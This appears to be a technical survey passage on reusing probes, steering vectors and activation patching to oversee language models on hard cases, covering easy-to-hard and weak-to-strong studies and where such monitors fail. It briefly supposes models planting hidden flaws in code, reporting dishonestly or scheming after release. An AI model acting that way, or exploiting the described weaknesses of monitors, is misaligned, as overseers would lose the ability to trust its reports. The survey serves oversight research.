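# Reusing internal representations from easy or familiar cases to oversee hard, unfamiliar ones

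## Probes, steering vectors and patched states, and the argument for reusing them

Reusing internal representations for oversight means fitting a tool to a language model's internal activations on cases whose answers people can check, then relying on it in cases where nobody can. The tool is usually simple, often a single direction in activation space or one stored state of the model. The idea belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to judge unaided.

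People can easily check whether a model has named the right capital or added two numbers correctly, but not whether a program of fifty thousand lines hides a deliberate flaw, or whether the model's reassuring summary of its work is honest. Tools that estimate whether an answer is right are most useful where people can't check it themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to write text that people rate highly may learn to make errors that those people can't detect. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes hard tasks for which people supply no labels from those for which they supply unreliable ones.

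Source cases are the labelled cases used to fit the tool, and target cases are the cases it is then used on. A gold label is one that everyone trusts as correct.

Some hard cases do have labels. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, includes a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows, and it now supplies labels for mathematics that very few people could referee. In December 2026 OpenAI published two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, is false. Morrison (2026) noted in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that one proof had a Lean version and the other did not yet, so the theorem had a machine-checked label but one of the arguments for it did not.

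Such a label also covers only the formal statement someone entered. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the statement doesn't exclude it. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and for some theorems that means reading thousands of lines of definitions. Most of what an overseer wants to know about a model, such as whether its advice is sound or whether it reports its own actions honestly, has no formal statement to check.

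### Layers, token positions and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector (a list of numbers, typically several thousand long) for each token position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

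h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds to the running total rather than overwriting it, so an early layer's contribution can remain available many layers later. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In what follows, "activation" usually means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

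Anyone who builds a tool must therefore choose a layer and a position. The last token of the prompt is a common choice. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the full stop at the end of a statement, where the model has processed the whole sentence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a simple probe that averages the scores it computes at every position. These choices are part of the tool, so a direction found at layer 15 over a full stop has no defined meaning at layer 30 in the middle of a word, although one can still compute a score there.

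### The three tools

A linear probe turns an activation into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a number that sets where the boundary lies. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any score z to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe to study what each layer of a network contributes. Fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged, and running one takes little more computation than calculating w·h.

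The weights can come from logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A cruder recipe needs no optimisation. Take the average activation of the true source cases, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The difference-in-means direction is the mean activation for one labelled group minus the mean for the other. When the labels are "true" and "false", it is often called a truth direction, although the subtraction doesn't guarantee that it represents truth. The same method can be applied to any property with two labelled groups. For example, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies it to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

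A probe only reads. A steering vector changes the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v points towards some behaviour, and the multiplier α sets how strongly to push towards it, or away from it if α is negative. v can come from a probe's weights, but it is more often a difference in means. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) use many pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer letter, one letter showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. They average the differences in activation at that letter, then add the result at every position after the user's prompt. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes other methods, including activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, and inference-time intervention, which works on the outputs of individual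 attention heads instead of the residual stream.

Activation patching replaces where steering adds. Run the model on input A and save the activation at a chosen layer ℓ and position i. Then run it on input B, and at the same place overwrite B's activation with the saved one:

h_(ℓ,i)(B) ← h_(ℓ,i)(A)

The second run then continues from the altered state. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which input A is "The Louvre is in" and input B is "The Colosseum is in". If the patched run's answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about the landmark that the model later uses. Marks and Tegmark do the same for truth, using two prompts that end with a statement placing a city in Canada. The statement is true in one prompt (Toronto) and false in the other (Chicago).

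Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to produce the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree, for example when the model has a backup route to the same answer.

A full patch copies everything in the saved activation, including information unrelated to truth. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower version, which copies only the activation's component along a probe's direction and leaves the rest of B's state unchanged. An overseer might reuse the saved state itself, for example by recording an activation while the model honestly answers a checkable question and later writing it into a run on a question that nobody can check.

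### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. The first is 2 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the second tracks how familiar the wording is. The person fitting the probe doesn't know what either coordinate represents and sees only four labelled points. The true statements are at (2, 1) and (2, 3), so their mean is (2, 2). The false ones are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their mean is (0, 0).

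The difference in means is w = (2, 2). A natural place for the boundary is halfway between the two means, at (1, 1), which requires b = −4. A fifth statement, from another source, is true but oddly worded and lies at (2, −2).

| Statement | Activation | Score w·h + b | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, true | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Source, true | (2, 3) | 6 | 0.998 |
| Source, false | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
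| Source, false | (0, −1) | −6 | 0.002 |
| Target, true | (2, −2) | −4 | 0.02 |

The probe classifies all four source cases correctly but misclassifies the fifth with high confidence. The true statements in the source cases also happened to have more familiar wording, so the difference in means gave familiarity as much weight as truth. A feature like this, which correlates with truth in the source cases but may not in the target cases, is a confound.

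Logistic regression would have done better on these numbers. When a straight line can separate the two groups, unregularized logistic regression tends towards the line that leaves the widest gap between them, and here that line depends only on the first coordinate. Marks and Tegmark construct a case where the difference in means does better. In their case, a second feature varies independently of truth, along a direction that is not orthogonal to the truth direction. This feature averages out of the difference in means, but logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from it. One cannot tell from the four points which case applies.

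### Contrast pairs

Contrast pairs can remove some confounds. Each pair consists of the same prompt ending once in "true" and once in "false" (or in "yes" and "no"). Exactly one version is correct, and both share the topic, the length and the wording up to the last token.

Some idealised algebra shows what this buys. Suppose the contributions to an activation simply add up. Let c stand for everything the two versions share, t and f for the effects of the words "true" and "false" themselves, and u for whatever distinguishes a correct completion from an incorrect one. Write s = 1 if "true" is the correct ending and s = −1 if it is not. The two activations are then c + t + su and c + f − su, and subtracting one from the other gives

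(t − f) + 2su

The shared content c cancels. The word effect t − f remains, but it is the same for every question. If half the questions have "true" as the correct ending, the average difference is exactly t − f, and subtracting it leaves 2su. Burns and colleagues do the equivalent before fitting anything, by subtracting the "yes" mean from the "yes" versions and the "no" mean from the "no" versions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fit some of their probes to the two activations of a pair joined end to end.

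In the worked example, contrast pairs would have removed any familiarity that came from the question itself, but not a feature that changes sign along with correctness. If the correct ending to every source question is also the one most people would give, u may represent "commonly believed" as easily as "true".

### Three ways for a tool to stay valid

Researchers often report a probe's quality as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to all of them or halving them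 all doesn't change it.

AUROC therefore measures only one kind of validity, whether the tool still ranks cases correctly. The fifth statement in the example is true and scored −4. A false statement with equally odd wording, at (0, −2), would score −8. The AUROC for this pair is 1, yet the probe classifies both statements as false. Correct ranking is enough for an overseer who has time to inspect the hundred most suspicious answers out of a million, but not for a system that blocks answers automatically. Ranking can also fail when familiarity varies between target cases. For example, a true statement at (2, −5) would score −10, below the false one.

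Automatic blocking requires a threshold that means the same thing on target cases as on source cases. A threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on source cases should give about the same rate on target cases, and about nine in ten statements assigned a probability of 0.9 should still be true. Mallen and colleagues raise this difficulty about a detector of unusual activations that they fit to truthful answers on easy questions. Its user would have to pick a threshold that classifies truthful answers to hard questions as normal, and the easy questions may be a poor guide for choosing it.

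Steering and patching depend on a third claim, that adding the direction still has the same effect. Adding v = (2, 2) with α = 1 to the false companion at (0, −2) moves it to (2, 0), which has the first coordinate of a true statement. If later layers use only the first coordinate, the model will treat the statement as true, so the direction keeps its effect on oddly worded statements even though the probe's threshold misjudged the true one at (2, −2). If later layers also use familiarity, for example to choose a tone, adding v will change that too. If the model determines truth some other way when the wording is odd, adding v may have no effect.

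A direction that ranks every case correctly may still have no effect when added to the model's activations because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a probe can find information that the model never uses. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a successful patch is evidence only about prompts like those in the experiment. "The tool generalises" can therefore mean that a probe stays accurate on new cases, that a steering vector still has its effect, or that a patch still works, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

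### The argument and its five premises

Burns and colleagues offer a reason to look inside the model and to expect these methods to carry over to cases that nobody can check. Information about what is true helps with many training tasks, so training may well produce an internal representation of it. Training can also reward false output, for instance when the model imitates human misconceptions. The output is then wrong, but the activations may still carry the right answer, which researchers call latent knowledge.

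Mallen and colleagues extend the argument from easy cases to hard ones. An overseer can check whether the model answered easy questions truthfully, so those questions provide trustworthy labels. A probe fitted on them might still track the truth on questions that are harder, or that the model answers untruthfully. In their view, the probe can succeed without being more accurate than the model's own output or a human reviewer, provided that it makes different mistakes, because disagreement between sources is then informative.

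The argument goes through only if five things hold:

1. The model has the knowledge that the overseer needs on the hard case.
2. The model encodes that knowledge on hard cases in the same way as on easy ones.
3. The labels on the easy cases pick out that encoding, and not something else that goes with it there.
4. The encoding survives when the model says something different from what it knows, and when the model itself has changed.
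5. If the tool stopped working, the overseer could notice without labels.

The two-dimensional example shows that the first three premises can fail in different ways. The first fails if the model doesn't encode whether a hard statement is true, because the true and false target cases then lie in the same place and no direction separates them. The second fails if the model encodes truth on hard cases along a third coordinate. The information is present, but a tool fitted to the first two coordinates misses it. The third premise failed for the fifth statement, where truth was encoded in the same place as before, but fitting to the labels had produced a direction that mixed truth with familiarity. This last failure is central to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

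An overseer who sees only the scores cannot easily tell these failures apart, but they need different remedies. More varied source cases may remove a confound, but they will not help if the model does not know the answer. Steering the model towards honesty will not help in that case either, because the model will still report what it wrongly believes.

The fourth premise matters because overseers worry most about cases in which a model's output doesn't match its knowledge, and a tool fitted only to honest answers was fitted without any such cases. The premise also matters for routine maintenance, because developers keep training their models, and each round of training can shift the directions an existing probe relies on.

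Unlike the other four premises, the fifth is not needed for a tool to work. A tool could work perfectly without it, but nobody would have good grounds for relying on the tool, because a failure would look the same as a success. Research on the other four premises faces a similar difficulty. Experimenters need gold labels to find out whether a tool worked on hard cases, so they use questions that are hard by some measure but that somebody has reliably answered. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) lists it as a limitation. The 2024 paper also lists a second limitation, which is that the questions are published, so the answers may have been in the model's training data and the model may be reciting them.

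## What makes a case hard, and how far training on easy cases carries

A question can be hard for people, meaning they can't reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, or hard for the model, meaning it doesn't know the answer. Overseers want reusable tools because some questions are hard for people, but a tool that reads the model's internal representations can't recover an answer the model doesn't know. Studies of easy-to-hard generalization (good performance on hard cases after training only on easy ones) have used both notions of difficulty, which partly explains why their findings differ.

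### Hard for people, hard for the model

| | The model knows | The model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| People can check | The capital of France | How often the letter "e" occurs on a long page, for a model that counts badly |
| People can't check | Whether a program of fifty thousand lines contains a flaw that the model planted | The result of an experiment that nobody has run and no theory predicts |

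A question with a known answer, such as the capital of France, can serve as an easy case for training a probe. A person can count the letters in a word and correct the model without such a tool. If a model planted a flaw in a program, its activations may represent that fact, and a probe might detect it.

The first premise fails in the experiment, so a probe would do no better than guessing, and steering towards honesty would at best produce an honest guess. Reuse can therefore help only with cases that are hard for people but within the model's knowledge.

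The information in a model's activations also depends on how long the model has been reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its written reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, the probes were accurate from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually. A tool that reads the activations before the model has worked out a hard answer may find nothing, even if the model later answers correctly.

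Human difficulty is a poor guide to which problems a model can solve. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used problems from a school mathematics competition, with difficulty scores based on students' performance. They trained linear probes on activations from just before the model began to answer, to predict either human difficulty or the model's own success rate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

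An overseer could try to predict from the question alone whether the model will get it right. *No Answer Needed* (2025) fits a difference-in-means direction for this on trivia questions. On other question sets, the direction predicted success better than a separate classifier that saw only the text of the question. But Lugoloobi and colleagues found that this method's AUROC was only about 0.6 to 0.7 on grade-school mathematics. When GPT-OSS-20B used higher reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of their own probes for predicting its successes fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

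### The supervision gap recovered

The most encouraging results come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, by Peter Hase and three colleagues. They used four question sets:

- ARC: school science questions for grades 3 to 8.
- MMLU-STEM-5: high-school and college questions in five technical subjects.
- StrategyQA: yes/no trivia questions that combine several facts.
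- GSM8k: grade-school mathematics word problems.

One study measured hardness in seven ways. Six describe the question in human terms: grade level, expert rating, the cognitive skill required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly a group of smaller models does on the question. The measures correlate only weakly, so a question that is hard by one may be easy by another.

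Hase and colleagues then supervised a model with easy or hard questions and tested it on hard ones. They did this by putting up to ten solved examples in the prompt, by fitting a linear probe to the unchanged model's activations, and by QLoRA, a light form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. The probe scores each answer option and picks the highest. Their summary statistic is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

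SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the examples used for supervision, and "Unsupervised" means prompting the model with no examples (zero-shot). Suppose the model scores 50% with no examples, 57% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones. The SGR is (57 − 50)/(60 − 50) = 0.7, so easy examples give 70% of the improvement that hard ones give, although the model still gets 43% of the hard questions wrong with easy examples.

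For Llama-2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model, prompting gave these results on hard questions:

| Question set | Hardness measure | SGR | 95% margin | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade level | 0.96 | ±0.10 | 1,588 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 0.98 | ±0.36 | 1,588 |
| ARC | Cognitive skill | 1.00 | ±0.20 | 1,588 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | High school or college | 0.97 | ±0.59 | 603 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 0.72 | ±0.93 | 427 |
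| GSM8k | Reasoning steps | 0.79 | ±0.60 | 333 |

The estimates all lie between 70% and 100%, but the margin of error for StrategyQA includes both no recovery and full recovery. SGR is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when supervision helps only a little. If training on hard examples raised accuracy from 50% to just 52%, a one-point error in the "Easy" score would change the SGR by 0.5. The ARC results, especially for grade level, are much more reliable than the other three.

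A wider gap in difficulty weakens the effect. On college science questions, SGR fell from 74% to 57% when the prompt examples came from 3rd grade instead of 8th grade.

Some of the benefit might come from showing the model what an answer should look like. On GSM8k as a whole, Llama-2-70b scored 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight worked ones, and eight examples seem unlikely to have taught it arithmetic. Hase and colleagues checked this on MMLU and StrategyQA with trivial questions in the right format, such as which of four foods is usually yellow. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples while the format stayed the same, so format didn't explain the whole benefit on those two benchmarks. They didn't run this check on GSM8k.

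Their cost and label-noise experiments used linear probes, so the results bear more directly on reuse. For the cost comparison, they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, and fitted probes on 10 to 320 examples. At equal cost, easy data gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. They then corrupted the labels, giving hard data twice the error rate of easy data. On MMLU, easy data was better once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. Experts make errors at that rate on difficult science questions, so an overseer may do better with clean easy labels even where hard labels exist.

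The 70–100% range comes from prompting, and QLoRA matched it on three of the four question sets. Hase and colleagues describe recovery as high across question sets for the two most effective methods, prompting and QLoRA. That description does not cover the linear probe.

### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less hopeful conclusion. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, which exam designers use to work out how hard each question is and how able each student is from the same set of answers. Here the students were language models. Kordi and colleagues took existing results from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six question sets, and fitted the Rasch model:

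P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i)))

θ_j is the ability of model j and β_i is the difficulty of question i. This is the sigmoid function again, applied to the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 0.5. A model two units above the question's difficulty has a chance of 0.88, and a model two units below it has a chance of 0.12. The fitting procedure looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded answers together, so a question that only strong models get right receives a high β.

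The formula gives each question a single difficulty, so it can't represent a question that a generally weak model is more likely to answer correctly than a strong one. β therefore measures difficulty for models in general, but an overseer needs to know how hard a question is for one particular model.

These difficulties were only weakly related to human measures of difficulty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8k but −0.08 on MATH.

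Kordi and colleagues sorted each question set into ten equal bins by difficulty. For each of seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they finetuned all the weights on one bin at a time and measured the change from zero-shot accuracy on the other nine. Most of the gains were in neighbouring bins. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, training on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins, but the benefit shrank quickly towards the harder half. When the training and test bins were far apart in difficulty, some models did worse than before finetuning. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions.

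Individual results can be noisy. MuSR, the smallest set, has about 76 questions per bin, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost six percentage points. MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 questions per bin, which reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points. The decline with distance is more convincing than any single figure because it recurs across question sets and models.

### Why the two studies disagree

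The studies use different baselines. If a model scores 80% with no training and 81% after training on either easy or hard questions, the SGR is 100% but the gain is only one point. A similar effect may explain the results on ARC, where Hase and colleagues found nearly full recovery and Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from any bin. The type of model also matters. Hase and colleagues worked mainly with a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to answer questions and probably had less room to improve.

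Kordi and colleagues point to the measure of difficulty. A question that is hard by grade level may be easy for models, so some of the transfer in the earlier study may have been between questions that were equally easy for the model. The measure also affects which premise an experiment tests. Most models fail the questions in the hardest bin, so a model with at most 14 billion parameters probably lacks the knowledge to answer many of them. Poor transfer to that bin may only mean that the first premise fails there, so it is weak evidence about whether the model encodes hard answers differently. One of the seven measures in the earlier study also came from models, and recovery stayed high on it. But those models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Llama-2-70b may have a good deal of knowledge that they lack.

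The studies also differ in training method. Kordi and colleagues retrained every weight, with five passes through each bin, while Hase and colleagues used at most 160 examples in their main comparisons and left the original weights unchanged. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easier instances of a task improved results on harder ones under every method tried except plain supervised finetuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tests on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on its own answers. Training on grade-school problems and training on very advanced ones led to average scores less than two points apart, although a mixture of difficulties generally beat both.

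Finetuning can damage abilities that a model already had. Fitting a probe to a model with frozen weights can't, although the probe may still be wrong on hard cases. The results from Kordi and colleagues are therefore a warning about retraining a model on easy cases, and only indirect evidence about such probes. The probes that Hase and colleagues fitted are direct evidence, but only for picking the best of several answers to the same question, which requires ranking those answers correctly and doesn't require a threshold.

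### Evaluators trained on easy problems

Judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so a judge trained on easy problems might stay useful on problems that are too hard for a solver with the same training. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by Sun and colleagues, tests this on MATH, which has five difficulty levels. The models had access to solutions and labels for levels 1 to 3, but only to questions for levels 4 and 5. The labels were meant to be reliable, unlike in weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.

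Sun and colleagues finetuned language models, called evaluators, to score solutions by the final answer, each step, or both. A separate model, the generator, wrote many solutions to each problem. Weighted voting adds up the evaluator's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. This beat a simple majority vote, and by a larger margin on the harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% accuracy on a 500-problem test covering all five difficulty levels.

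They also used the evaluators as a source of reward for further training, which had less effect on hard problems. The best 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.8% to 34.0% overall. It rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones, or about three more problems out of roughly 260.

Using an evaluator trained on introductory programming exercises to choose the best of 16 attempts raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on interview questions from 3.3% to 10.7%. On competition questions, the model solved three out of 100, up from none. Choosing among attempts can help only if at least one is correct, so the model's own ability still limits the gains.

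Leaving hard cases out of training lowers performance when evaluators can judge those cases. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), with a language model as judge, a model scored 43.41 after training on problems with hard-to-verify answers and 41.18 after training on problems with easy-to-verify ones. With a simple rule as judge, training on the hard-to-verify problems gave the lower score (35.67 against 39.63), because the rule was less accurate at rewarding those answers.

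Going from level 3 to level 5 of a mathematics competition is a small step compared with what overseers may need. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers training models to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that they can then predict whether a model will scheme after release. Predicting scheming is a different kind of task, and the results on MATH offer little guidance about it.

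### Frozen probes on harder questions

Boppana and colleagues trained probes on MMLU-Redux to predict the answer a model will give, whether or not it is correct, and then applied them to the harder GPQA-Diamond without refitting. Further training on 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference. The probes' confidence carried over well enough to decide when the model could stop reasoning, which cut its token use on GPQA by 30% at similar accuracy. This is some evidence that a confidence threshold can still work on harder questions. These probes combine activations from many positions, and ordinary linear probes performed near chance.

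Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe for correctness can predict errors just by recognising hard questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) measures this effect on published solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Predicting whether an attempt succeeds from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem gives an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range reported for published probes, even though it uses no information about the attempt itself. A second test used a smaller, 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. On 22 of those problems, a probe had to compare attempts at the same problem. Its AUROC was 0.490 near the start and never rose above 0.556.

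*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that, after controlling for difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning add little to telling right answers from wrong ones across different questions, but still help when the answers are to the same question. Weighted voting and multiple-choice probes also compare answers to the same question, so recognising a hard question gives them no advantage.

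Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a much larger gap between the training and test tasks. They fitted a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. A probe fitted without labels to a balanced set of command sequences reached 0.75 on the smaller model, so the direction learned from the easy labels had missed some of the relevant information in the model's activations.

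Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on a mix of solutions to GSM8k problems and political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. A good tool would give the solutions scores near the extremes and the political claims scores in the middle. Several methods ranked the mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But for every method that worked without labels on the hard cases, including the probe fitted on number comparisons, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the spread in scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both. An overseer who saw only the scores would have thought the political claims almost as clearly true or false as the mathematics.

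## What weak-to-strong results show about knowledge already in the model

An overseer who can reliably label only easy cases can also label the hard ones and accept that many of those labels will be wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model trained on such labels learns the task or just the mistakes. Collin Burns was also the first author of the 2022 paper on latent knowledge, with different co-authors.

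### A strong model with a weak supervisor

A small model stands in for the fallible human:

1. Finetune the small model on gold labels for a task. It becomes the weak supervisor.
2. Use it to label a new set of cases.
3. Finetune a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Finetune another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The summary statistic is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

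PGR = (Student − Weak) / (Ceiling − Weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. When predicting which chatbot reply people preferred, students usually recovered about 10%. Results on the language tasks improved greatly when the researchers added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

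PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy, whereas the statistic Hase and colleagues used measures improvement over the strong model's own accuracy without supervision. A positive PGR therefore doesn't show that the weak labels helped. On chess, some strong models finetuned on very weak supervisors' labels did worse than the same model without finetuning.

In easy-to-hard training, the unlabelled hard cases may work differently from the labelled easy ones. Weak-to-strong training has labels for every kind of case, but the student may learn to reproduce the errors in them. Discarding the labels the supervisor is unsure about makes weak-to-strong training more like easy-to-hard training. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the most confident 5% to 20% of labels, which helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

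A pure easy-to-hard test on chess used correct labels for puzzles below a difficulty cutoff. The cutoffs ranged from 800 to 1300 on the chess rating scale. On puzzles rated above 2000, the finetuned models did about as well as without finetuning, or slightly worse.

### What a probe can read after weak training

Training on weak labels might also change how the strong model represents the task. To find out, Burns and colleagues fitted linear probes to the model's final activations and averaged the accuracy over a subset of the language tasks:

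| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe the original model, using gold labels | 72% |
| Finetune on weak labels, then probe using gold labels | 78% |
| Finetune on gold labels | 82% |

A linear probe trained on gold labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model first finetuned on weak labels. That closed 60% of the gap between gold-label probing and gold-label finetuning, which reached 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read with a linear probe. The probe's 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly finetuned model's own output, so the activations carried correct answers that the output didn't give.

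But the probe that reached 78% needs gold labels for the task, which an overseer doesn't have on hard cases. Its accuracy shows how much a linear probe could read from the activations with those labels, which may be more than an overseer could find. Its training labels also covered the same mixture of cases as the test, so the result doesn't show whether gold labels on the easy cases alone would lead to the same direction. Burns and colleagues suggest finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then fitting a probe by a method that needs only weak labels, but their comparison didn't include that combination. It also covered only the last layer, and probes at earlier layers might have done better than 72% on the original model.

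A student can beat its supervisor even when the strong model's weights are frozen. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues used labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to fit a linear probe to the activations of a stronger model, DINO. The probe reached 64.2%, against 74.9% with gold labels, for a PGR of about 41%. DINO had learned from images without any labels, so the improvement can't have come from memorized labels.

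### Why a student can beat its labels

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) attribute the gain to the difference between what the weak and strong models represent. They give an example that readers can work through by hand.

Let the true label y be a number with mean 0 and variance 1, so that always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1. The weak model has one useful feature, which mixes the label with unrelated noise ζ, also of variance 1:

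q = √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ

Here η, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of signal in the feature. The strong model has y itself as a feature. Neither model's designer knows this, and each model fits a linear function to the labels it receives.

The weak model trains on gold labels. Its best prediction is √η·q, which multiplies out to

η·y + √(η(1 − η))·ζ

The student then trains on these predictions. None of its useful features contains ζ, and ζ is unrelated to y, so the noise averages out. The best it can do is predict η·y. The mean squared errors follow:

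| Quantity | Formula | With η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's error | 1 − η | 0.30 |
| Student's error | (1 − η)² | 0.09 |
| Squared difference between student and weak model | η(1 − η) | 0.21 |

The student's predictions are 0.7y, so it ranks every case correctly and its only error is in scale. A probe with the same kind of error would rank cases perfectly but be poorly calibrated.

In the full version, both models also have a very large number of random coordinates. The student can use these to fit the weak labels, including their errors, almost perfectly on its training cases, but what it memorises this way has almost no effect on new cases. The student can therefore agree closely with the weak labels during training and still show a large gain on new cases.

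The general theorem concerns the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the ceiling model. For n cases with gold labels y, it is approximately

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

P_w keeps the part of the labels that the weak model can express with its main features, so (I − P_w)y is the part it misses. P_s then keeps the portion of that missing part that the strong model can express. In the example, the weak model's error consists of 0.3y and a multiple of ζ. The strong model inherits only the 0.3y, because it can express y but not ζ.

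Leaving out y gives a number that can be computed from the two models' activations alone, without labels. Xue and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the student's error on eight datasets. Each comparison kept the strong model fixed and varied the supervisor, so the number helps to choose between supervisors but doesn't estimate how accurate the student will be. It also requires the supervisor's activations, which are unavailable when the supervisor is a person.

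### Misfit

The three errors in the example add up: 0.30 = 0.09 + 0.21. This is a special case of a result by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They call the student's error measured against the weak labels the misfit, and prove that

student's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit

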